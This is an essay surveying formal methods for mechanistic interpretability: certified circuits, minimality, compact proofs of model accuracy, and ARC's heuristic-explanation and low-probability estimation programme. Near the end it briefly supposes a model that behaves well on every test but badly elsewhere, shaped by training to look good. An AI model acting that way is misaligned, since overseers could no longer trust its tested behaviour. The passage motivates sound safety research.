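Suppose a network with one input z and two neurons outputs ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1), and the circuit is the first neuron alone, with the second fixed at 0. At z = 0.9 the second neuron is off, so the network and the circuit both output 0.9. At z = 1.2 the network outputs 1.4 and the circuit outputs 1.2. Someone who samples only z = 0.9 would report perfect faithfulness. Over the region from 0.6 to 1.2, the circuit is input-robust only if the tolerance δ is at least 0.2.

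Fixing the outside components at 0 is arbitrary, and Miller and colleagues had shown how much faithfulness scores depend on such choices. A second definition therefore covers a whole range of replacement values. A circuit is patching-robust if the input x stays fixed while the outside components take the activations they would have on any input in the region:

for every z in Z: |C(x, with the rest taken from z) − G(x)| ≤ δ.

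This is resampled patching, except that the replacement values come from every input in the region instead of a few sampled ones.

### A network stacked on its own circuit

A verifier checks one network at a time, but both definitions compare two networks. Hadad and colleagues therefore copy the circuit and join the copy to the full network, making one larger network that a verifier can check.

To check input robustness, they give both halves the same input and have the combined network output both sets of scores. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the two scores for the correct class differ by more than δ. If it proves that there is none, the guarantee holds for the circuit. In the two-neuron example with δ = 0.1, it could return z = 1.2 as a counterexample.

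To check patching robustness, they give the halves separate inputs. The copy runs on x and the full network on z, and extra connections carry the activations of all components outside the circuit from the full network into the copy. Checking both properties together takes three networks, one to supply the replacement values, one to supply the correct scores, and one to serve as the circuit. The verifier therefore has to handle a combined network up to three times the size of the original, and it has to repeat the check for every component the search tries to remove.

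### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole network always agrees with itself, so a guarantee is worth having only for a smaller circuit. But "smallest" can mean several things, which Hadad and colleagues separate with a toy network of six components. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, and its output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

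v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = 0.

The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the network outputs x2. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x2 for all four inputs when the missing components are set to 0.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its components breaks it | all six |
| locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
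| subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v2, v4 |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 shows why local minimality is weak. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, yet removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which works alone. The pair v2 and v4 cannot be reduced this way, since neither computes x2 without the other, but it is still twice the size of the smallest circuit.

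Hadad and colleagues give v1 to v5 as an example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal. This seems to be a mistake, because removing any one of those five components changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The circuit with all six components is a better example, because removing v6 doesn't change the output.

Weaker kinds of minimality take fewer checks to find. Adolfi and colleagues introduced a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so about six for a network of 34 components. Trying to remove each component once takes 34 checks. Repeating that pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but could take several hundred checks.

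### When adding a component breaks the circuit

The deletion algorithm for abductive explanations needs only one pass because a sufficient set of input features stays sufficient as it grows. Neural circuits can lack this property, which is called monotonicity. In the toy network, v1 alone outputs x2, but v1 and v2 together output x1 XOR x2. If we run the deletion algorithm on all six components, it removes only v6, whatever order we use, so it returns five components even though one is sufficient.

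If faithfulness is monotonic, one pass is enough here too for the algorithm to reach a subset-minimal circuit, because a component that was needed when more of the network was present is still needed after the algorithm removes others.

Hadad and colleagues looked for a definition of faithfulness that is monotonic by construction. They require both kinds of robustness, over a patching region that contains the input region. They also require the activations to be closed under concatenation, meaning that if one input produces certain activations in one group of components, and a second input produces certain activations in another group, then some single input must produce both.

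The toy network fails the condition because v2 and v3 are always equal, so no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1. If we test such impossible combinations anyway, v1 no longer passes, since changing v2 without v3 flips the output. Any circuit that lacks one of the first five components also fails. Faithfulness is now monotonic and the deletion algorithm finds the smallest circuit, but that circuit has five components even though the network only copies x2.

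Read literally, the condition also fails in nearly every network with more than one layer. Setting the whole first layer to its activations for one input determines the second layer's activations, so the second layer can't be set to its activations for a different input unless the two happen to be the same. Hadad and colleagues don't report testing the condition on the networks in their experiments. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the circuits they found are subset-minimal, and checking this directly for a circuit of 16 neurons would require testing more than 65,000 smaller ones. The robustness guarantees are unaffected because they don't depend on monotonicity.

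### Circuits and blocking sets

Monotonicity also extends the hitting-set duality between abductive and contrastive explanations to circuits and blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit.

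The AND-first network, which computes f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), is a simple example of redundancy. At the input (1, 1, 1), setting either the connection from x1 or the hidden unit h to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. The only blocking set is therefore the pair, and either member alone is a smallest circuit. GPT-2 small's backup heads are redundant in the same way. Testing components one at a time misses this redundancy, but a search for blocking sets also tests pairs and larger groups.

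The search of Hadad and colleagues tests each component alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. After each round, it computes the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, so if the verifier certifies the set as faithful, no smaller circuit exists. They solve this hitting-set problem with RC2, a program by Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, so two founders of formal explanation helped write software used to find neural circuits.

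They ran this on a digit classifier with 34 neurons, testing groups of up to three, which takes at most 6,579 checks per image. They ran 14 checks at a time, since the checks are independent. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, groups of up to three would need nearly 500,000 checks, each much harder. On the digits, the deletion algorithm never produced a circuit smaller than the bound, and some of its circuits matched the bound. A match would prove that the circuit is the smallest possible, again provided that faithfulness is monotonic.

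### Certified circuits on four small networks

The main experiment compared two versions of the deletion algorithm. One checked each removal on three images of the same class, and the other used the verifier to check each removal on the whole region around those images. Both versions set components outside the circuit to 0. In the convolutional networks, the components are filters, each of which detects one small pattern anywhere in the image.

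| Task | Components in the network | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| German road signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

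The sampled version took about 0.3 seconds or less on every task. All the certified circuits were robust, which the algorithm guarantees by removing a component only when the verifier proves that the circuit stays robust without it. This guarantee made the circuits only slightly larger. On the digits, the certified circuits had about three more neurons than the sampled ones and included nearly all of the sampled ones' neurons.

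The sampled version is a weak baseline, though, because it used three images and wasn't required to be robust around them. Testing each removal on a few hundred slightly altered images, or on alterations chosen to make the circuit fail, would take seconds and might close much of the gap. Hadad and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The figure of 19.2 per cent also depends on what counts as a failure. The test requires the circuit's score for the correct class to stay within 2 of the full network's, and a circuit can narrowly fail it and still classify every image correctly. In another test on the digits, the circuit only had to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin. Under that rule, 73 per cent of sampled circuits were robust, so the guarantee made less difference. It also required many more neurons, 12 against about 5 for the sampled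 circuits.

Circuits certified over larger regions had to include more of the network, in some cases almost all of it. When the permitted pixel change on the digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified circuits grew to nearly 29 of the 34 neurons. When the permitted change on the runway images rose from 0.005 to 0.01, the average circuit kept 7.9 of the 8 filters.

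Patching robustness gave broadly similar results. On the digits, 58 per cent of circuits found with zero patching and 56 per cent of those found with mean patching stayed faithful when the replacement values ranged over a small region. But here the certified circuits were smaller, with 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero patching and 19 for mean patching. The smaller size is less of an advantage than it seems, given where the replacement values come from.

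The patched values come from images almost identical to the original, so the components outside the circuit keep nearly their normal activations. In the two-neuron example at x = 0.9, if the patching region runs only from 0.85 to 0.95, the first neuron's activation hardly moves and the output changes by at most 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the verifier would certify a circuit with no components, although the first neuron produces the entire output. The experiments on digits also show this tendency. Shrinking the permitted change from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the average certified circuit from 23 neurons to 11, and in one run of the combined test, which Hadad and colleagues excluded, the circuit was empty. Mechanistic researchers usually patch in values from a quite different input to remove the information that a component carries.

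Hadad and colleagues say their main limitation is that their method depends on verifiers, and they expect it to apply more widely as verifiers improve. All four of their networks are small vision models. The limits on proving properties of large models are even tighter here, because each check involves two or three linked networks.

### Weaker guarantees for larger models

One way to reach larger models is to guarantee a different property, such as stability. Swapping a few examples in a dataset can change the circuit a researcher finds, and *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that works with any existing search algorithm. The method deletes each example with a probability of, say, 60 per cent, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than 95 per cent of the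 runs.

The guarantee works because each example is deleted in 60 per cent of the runs, so changing one example can affect at most 40 per cent of them. A component that appeared in 95 per cent of runs would still appear in at least 55 per cent, which is a majority. Because 1,000 runs only estimate these percentages, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence and is not a proof in the solver researcher's sense. But the method needs no verifier, and by reusing some calculations it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

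This took little enough computation to run on GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, the stable circuit had 58 per cent fewer edges than the ordinary one and still got every test sentence right. But the guarantee is only that the search would return the same components, which could still be the wrong ones.

On a set of photographs that the full classifier gets right only 7 per cent of the time, the stable circuits scored 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. Also, a circuit that correctly labels images the model gets wrong isn't faithful to the model, at least on those images.

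Another option is to change the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a network of GPT-2's size in which the researchers removed a step called normalisation and replaced some attention heads with short programs. They then verified a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks, over a stated set of 1,280 prompts. They chose to build something verifiable after failing to find a suitable circuit. This is a real proof at the scale of a language model, but it covers only the altered model and those prompts.

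### Should researchers list every account?

None of these guarantees identifies a single correct circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that Hadad and colleagues' method certifies a circuit's behaviour but does not supply a unique correct answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops minimality from its definition of a circuit because minimal circuits are so hard to find, and acknowledges that circuits are then not unique.

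Méloux and colleagues showed how far from unique circuit explanations are by varying the size of their logic-gate networks. The median number of combinations of a perfect circuit and a consistent interpretation of it was 38 in networks with two neurons in each of the two hidden layers, and 910,000 in networks with five. The larger figure is an undercount because they skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one such combination. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. Those layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed the task.

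When there are multiple explanations, formal researchers typically list them all, or at least all the minimal ones. This solves part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including those with useless parts. In the six-component XOR network, 16 of the 64 possible circuits are faithful, but only five are subset-minimal: v1 alone, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. These five don't contradict each other, since each shows only that certain components are enough.

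Listing every account helps much less when the accounts conflict about what the components compute. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs A and B that are each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. To read it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold between low and high activation. The neuron computes A OR B if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and A AND B if it is between 1 and 2. When the neurons after it can also be labelled to fit either reading, both readings pass the consistency test. A complete list of such readings would be accurate but of little use for understanding how the network works.

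In this example, the two readings conflict only because the researcher insists on describing the neuron as a logic gate. The neuron counts how many of its inputs are on, and both gates are crude approximations of that count. Méloux and colleagues used only Boolean circuits so that they could search exhaustively. Some of their hundreds of thousands of readings may conflict for the same reason, though it's hard to say how many.

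They are undecided about whether uniqueness matters. They discuss the possibility of judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the model, in which case several can be good at once. They also point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

If researchers want a single answer, a solver could be more useful for telling rival accounts apart than for listing them. It would need to search beyond the usual interchange interventions, because both XOR algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested passed all of those. For example, setting the adding neuron to 1 while A and B are both 0 might show whether later neurons respond to a count of 1 as they do to 0 or as they do to 2.

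### Testing the intermediate steps

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose stricter tests based on abstract interpretation, the technique for analysing programs that Geiger and colleagues had linked to causal abstraction. The researcher describes the network as a program with the same number of steps. She also supplies two translations for each step: α turns activations into the program's symbols, and γ turns symbols back into activations. The basic requirement is that

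α(the network's state after step i) = the program's state after step i

for all but a fraction ε of inputs. There are four such axioms. Two compare the intermediate states, and two replace part of the network with the program's translated output and check whether the final answer changes. Each pair tests single steps and also everything up to a given step, since small errors can build up.

Their main example is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that they trained on 2-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true when each of its clauses is an OR of two variables or their negations. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right 99.76 per cent of the time.

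The first half of the network parses the formula. At the end of each clause, it stores which two terms the clause contains, and the output of the researchers' program matched these stored terms on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas. The second half uses brute force, which is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments. It has 34 neurons that respond to formulas that particular assignments make true. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers that the formula can be satisfied.

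Palumbo and colleagues described those 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron fires if any assignment on its own list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which can also express cases where a satisfying assignment makes a neuron less active.

| Description of the neurons | Error in predicting which neurons fire | Error in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
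| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The figures are upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence. A researcher who checked only the final answer would choose the simple lists, although they are clearly the worse account of what the neurons do. The axioms can therefore distinguish two accounts that look about equally good when judged by the final answer alone, which the XOR networks had shown to be necessary. Still, neither account describes the neurons very accurately. The decision trees' low error in the final answer also depended on restoring active neurons at an exaggerated strength when translating back into activations. At ordinary strength, that error rose from 1.3 to 24.9 per cent.

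Here the formal field contributed definitions more than proofs. The axioms are modelled on program analysis, but Palumbo and colleagues checked them on random formulas, so the results are error rates and not guarantees. They did use a solver, Z3, to check whether the neuron descriptions in their extracted program would decide every 2-SAT formula correctly. Using the solver on the program rather than the network is sensible, because the program is short and much easier to reason about.

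Logic can also supply the hypothesis to test. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) started from a formal language for describing what transformers can compute. It prescribes a three-stage solution for adding one to a binary number. They turned this solution into a causal model, searched a trained transformer for each stage and found all three. They also searched for deliberately wrong solutions, which matched only at chance level. This control matters because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough search can find any algorithm in any network. The work appeared at KR, where formal researchers have often published.

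In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) use logic to compare circuits that researchers have already found. Their method, inductive logic programming, learns general rules from examples. Here the examples are circuits, and the rules describe how their parts connect. One rule covers another if its variables can be filled in so that all its conditions appear in the other. For example, "an attention head feeds a later MLP" covers the more specific rule "an attention head feeds a later MLP, which feeds the output". Researchers can then state precisely whether two circuits are of the same kind, even in models of different sizes.

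According to Aljaafari and colleagues, these rules separate types of circuit considerably better than standard ways of comparing graphs. They might also make thousands of circuits manageable by sorting them into a few kinds. But the rules describe whatever circuits the search produced, so if a circuit is unfaithful or full of unnecessary parts, its logical description will be too.

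## Whether understanding mechanisms makes proofs shorter

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by using it to prove something about the network. Solvers and verifiers run out of time on large networks partly because they search without an explanation of what the network has learned to do. If mechanistic interpretability researchers could provide that explanation, a proof might need far fewer steps.

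### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all these inputs, whereas most verification work proves something about the inputs close to a given one.

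Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that a program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a run of that program on one network's weights. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They devised 102 of these programs and tried them on all 151 networks.

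The simplest program, brute force, runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations.

To do better, the researchers reverse-engineered one network and then took measurements to check that the others worked the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4. It then copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 39, 40, 39, 39, the 40 gets 53 per cent of the attention and the three 39s share the rest, so the answer is 40. A number ten below the maximum has little effect, because it gets about four millionths as much attention as the maximum. The order of the numbers hardly matters either. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

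The second program, which they call cubic, uses part of this account. Take the input 12, 40, 7, 25. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design gets this input right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. Each simpler input keeps the maximum and the last number, and contains at most one other number. The proof works because attention takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions, so a mixture of 12s and 7s can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. Because order hardly matters, the program can also assume the worst order for each set of numbers without losing much. That leaves at most about a million cases, and each takes few operations because the program multiplies the weight matrices together once, in advance.

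A cubic proof still has to check the maximum, the last number and the third number jointly. The sub-cubic programs check only two of them at a time. Because the head attends more to larger numbers, the programs can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one case. They use the worst case for whatever they have separated.

| Program | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers |
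|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without rearrangement | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column estimates how much of the network's behaviour each proof takes as given. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof needs only about 16,000 numbers, because the account of the mechanism explains the rest.

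The rearrangement in the table shows how a proof can lose accuracy needlessly. Suppose a score is the sum of −y and y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum is z, so it is never below 0. But a program that computes the worst case of each part separately will use y = 10 for the first and y = 0 for the second, and get −10, which no input can produce. Gross and colleagues take the average of the second part over z, which is y + 0.5, and move it into the first part. The worst cases are now 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0. To see that this will help, one has to know which quantities vary a lot and which hardly vary, and the researchers had learned that from studying the mechanism.

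The cubic proof's advantage in length over brute force grows as the input gets longer. According to Gross and colleagues' formulas for proof length, adding a fifth number to the input would make the brute-force proof 80 times longer and the cubic proof only 1.6 times longer. They could run brute force on inputs of at most four numbers.

### Noise that nobody can explain

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, mainly because real networks only approximately follow the researchers' account. In the matrix that controls attention, the pattern "larger number, more attention" is about 600 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and does little harm in practice, but a proof must account for it, so the program assumes that every unexplained part takes the value that damages accuracy most. Gross and colleagues compare this to patching in the worst possible activations.

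Worst-case errors add up much faster than typical ones. If a network adds 100 independent errors that are each +1 or −1, the total is typically about 10 and at worst 100. If the next layer adds 100 such totals, the error is typically about 100 and at worst 10,000. The researchers ran into a similar problem when they tried to shorten the proof by approximating each of the four matrices behind the attention pattern separately. The bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

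Better understanding did help. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the single pattern more closely. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they suspect this is because they don't fully understand how the network copies. But they think in many cases there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. If so, more research on the mechanism would not solve the problem.

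### Two accounts of group-operation networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to settle a disagreement about how small networks combine rearrangements of five objects. Researchers had trained the networks to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements and name the one that results from doing both in turn. One group concluded that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Another group studied the same kind of network and concluded that neurons sort the rearrangements into classes, for example by where they send a particular object.

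Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. Roughly, the neurons work with a small set of vectors that every rearrangement only shuffles among themselves. In an ideal network built this way, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the correct one, so all 14,400 pairs of inputs are alike and one run checks them all. The proof then has to bound how far the real network's scores are from the ideal network's. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the ideal network, say, and the error can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right too.

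The researchers tested the new proof on 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers found that many of these networks did not work as their account described, for instance because some of the expected neurons were missing. A proof based on the account that sorts rearrangements into classes guaranteed nothing for any network.

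Saving a second and a half has little practical value, and the exercise was more useful as a test of mechanistic accounts. The group that proposed the sorting account had supported it with interventions on the network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which that account could not be true. They caution that a useless bound doesn't necessarily mean the account is wrong, because someone may have translated a good account into a clumsy proof, and the sorting account did contain some correct observations.

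Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their discussion of what makes a good explanation with this disagreement. They compare compact proofs with sparse autoencoders, the search for neural circuits and a method based on clustering. They judge compact proofs promising because the method accounts for more of the qualities of a good explanation, including simplicity. Jaburi had helped write the paper on rearrangements, so he is not a neutral judge, but the point about simplicity is sound. Proof length penalizes an explanation that includes most of the network, whereas a faithfulness score improves as a researcher adds components and has no such penalty.

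### Presuming no structure

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released with their paper, argues that the notion of proof is "too strict" for large networks. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. This often means proving that something has no structure, which is notoriously difficult. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but when the post appeared they considered a proof out of reach.

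They have a good reason to expect it, though. If the digits follow no pattern, each of the ten should appear equally often. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to reason about networks in the same way. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes there is no structure beyond what has been pointed out, makes the best estimate on that basis, and revises it if someone points out more structure.

Mechanistic researchers already do this informally. When the Circuits thread explained how one curve detector activates another, it didn't prove that no other neuron cancels the effect. Readers reasonably assumed that none did, since nobody had found one. ARC also tried the approach on the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher, drafted an explanation that follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much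 closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds, although an estimate, unlike a proved lower bound, can be too high.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC also needed a way to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones, since it could no longer use the length of a proof. Its answer is surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The cost of an explanation is

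total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. An explanation is better when the total of the two terms is lower.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a Boolean circuit whose top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs. Each half contains seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations.

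| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also, the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also, the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 "true" outputs is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, which is one bit. But an OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three times out of four. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND, and reduces the surprise of each output to log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

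The next explanation compares the two halves. Each input to a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs if we include the two inputs to the final gate. In the first layer, exactly one member of every pair has a NOT gate. In the later layers, either both have one or neither does. Stating this pattern takes 15 more bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree slightly, which raises the chance of "true" from 75 to 78.1 per cent, barely enough to justify the extra bits.

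The last one adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. Since NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true" and no surprise remains.

Only this last explanation is a proof. The earlier ones still reduced the surprise, and explanations like them may be the best that exist for many systems. The post's author built the Boolean circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating a copy of it, so he doesn't expect anyone to find an explanation below 23 bits.

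### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC has since narrowed the idea to the matching sampling principle, a claim that experiments can test. The claim is that for any network design, some method can estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton presented this as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

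The method has to be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to define. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers from June 2026, gives a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In one example, the task is to estimate what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 100 of them and find that 60 do. Sampling alone would give an estimate of 60 per cent for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator starts from a presumption of one half, corrects it for the 100 numbers checked, and keeps the presumption for the rest.

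The distinction matters for safety because a model that behaves well on every test might still behave badly elsewhere. Sampling cannot measure a failure too rare to appear in the sample. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that calculation can sometimes measure such failures. The method starts with a formula for the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and further statistics of that kind. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A formula gives this value directly, while an average over 100 samples would typically be wrong by about 0.06.

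On networks with two hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, their best methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. The methods did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, they could estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs, with a typical error below 30 per cent. Sampling 5,700 inputs would nearly always miss such an event.

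All of these networks had random weights, so they had learned no mechanism to discover. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has started a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), but it also uses random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

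A trained network would need an explanation of its structure as well as a general method, and the work on finding such explanations is much less developed. ARC's researcher says there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The finished weights may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and in the worst case a network's weights could be like that. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training, whereas most work on neural circuits starts from the finished weights.

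The critics include David Matolcsi, a former staff member of the Alignment Research Center, and the center's website lists his posts on the obstacles. One obstacle is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. But if that can count as a brute fact in an explanation, so might "the model behaves well when asked to", which is the claim that needs explaining. The center's current reply is to learn facts about the data by sampling, but never facts about the model. Training may have shaped the model to look good, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose.

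In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, describes two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation in principle, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he puts at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

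### Guarantees for a stated set of inputs

Supporters of formal methods can accept everything ARC says about large networks and still disagree with its approach, by proving narrower claims about a model rather than that it never produces harmful output. Software engineers already work this way. Nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that one routine in it never touches memory it shouldn't, or that a repair removes a fault without creating another.

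For a neural network, this would mean tracing a fault to particular components, changing them, and proving that the change works for every input in a stated set. The proof would have to show that the fault never occurs unless those components are active, and that the change leaves the model's other behaviour on the set as it was. Because both claims cover every input in the set, establishing them requires a solver rather than tests on a sample. This approach also avoids the problem of rival neural circuits, because the proof only has to show that the chosen account is good enough to control the behaviour, even though others may be too.

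The value of such a proof depends on which inputs it covers. The proof about closing quotation marks covered 1,280 prompts, few enough for a computer to run the model on all of them, so nobody needs to understand the mechanism to be sure of the outputs. Understanding becomes necessary when there are too many inputs to test. A template with five gaps and 1,000 possible words for each gives 10^15 prompts. But a proof covering that many inputs also has to bound the unexplained parts of the network, where it meets the same problem with noise that Gross and colleagues had.

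A stated set also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, and ARC worries most about failures that nobody has foreseen. But an estimate that might be wrong is of little use to someone who wants to certify the repair of a known fault. On present evidence the more modest programme is ahead, because researchers have proved results about trained networks, though small ones, while ARC's estimators have good guarantees only for random networks.

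### When AI systems write the proofs

Gross and colleagues designed their proof strategies by hand for a network with a single attention head. Few researchers would repeat that effort for a larger model. AI systems could change this, since they can now write proofs in the language Lean. A small trusted program checks every step of a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it.

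*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), a paper on the theory of training, includes Lean versions of its two central theorems. It recommends that theoretical results about simple models should increasingly come with machine-checked proofs, now that language models have made them practical. Its theorems concern how training behaves in general. To prove in Lean what one trained network does, somebody first has to express that network in Lean, and *TorchLean* (2026) is an attempt to formalise neural networks there.

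The proofs in this section require finding an argument and running a calculation, and AI systems reduce the work of the first much more directly than the second. They might find structure that people missed, such as a compact description of how the attention head copies numbers, which would shorten the calculation as well. But where the errors have no structure, no short argument exists, and a better prover would get the same loose bound. The hardness results for explanations also hold no matter who writes the proof.

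AI systems could speed up work on estimates as well as proofs. Christiano writes that they can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and he is hiring someone to lead that effort. The choice between proofs and estimates therefore depends more on how much of a trained network's behaviour has a compact explanation than on whether people or AI systems do the mathematics.

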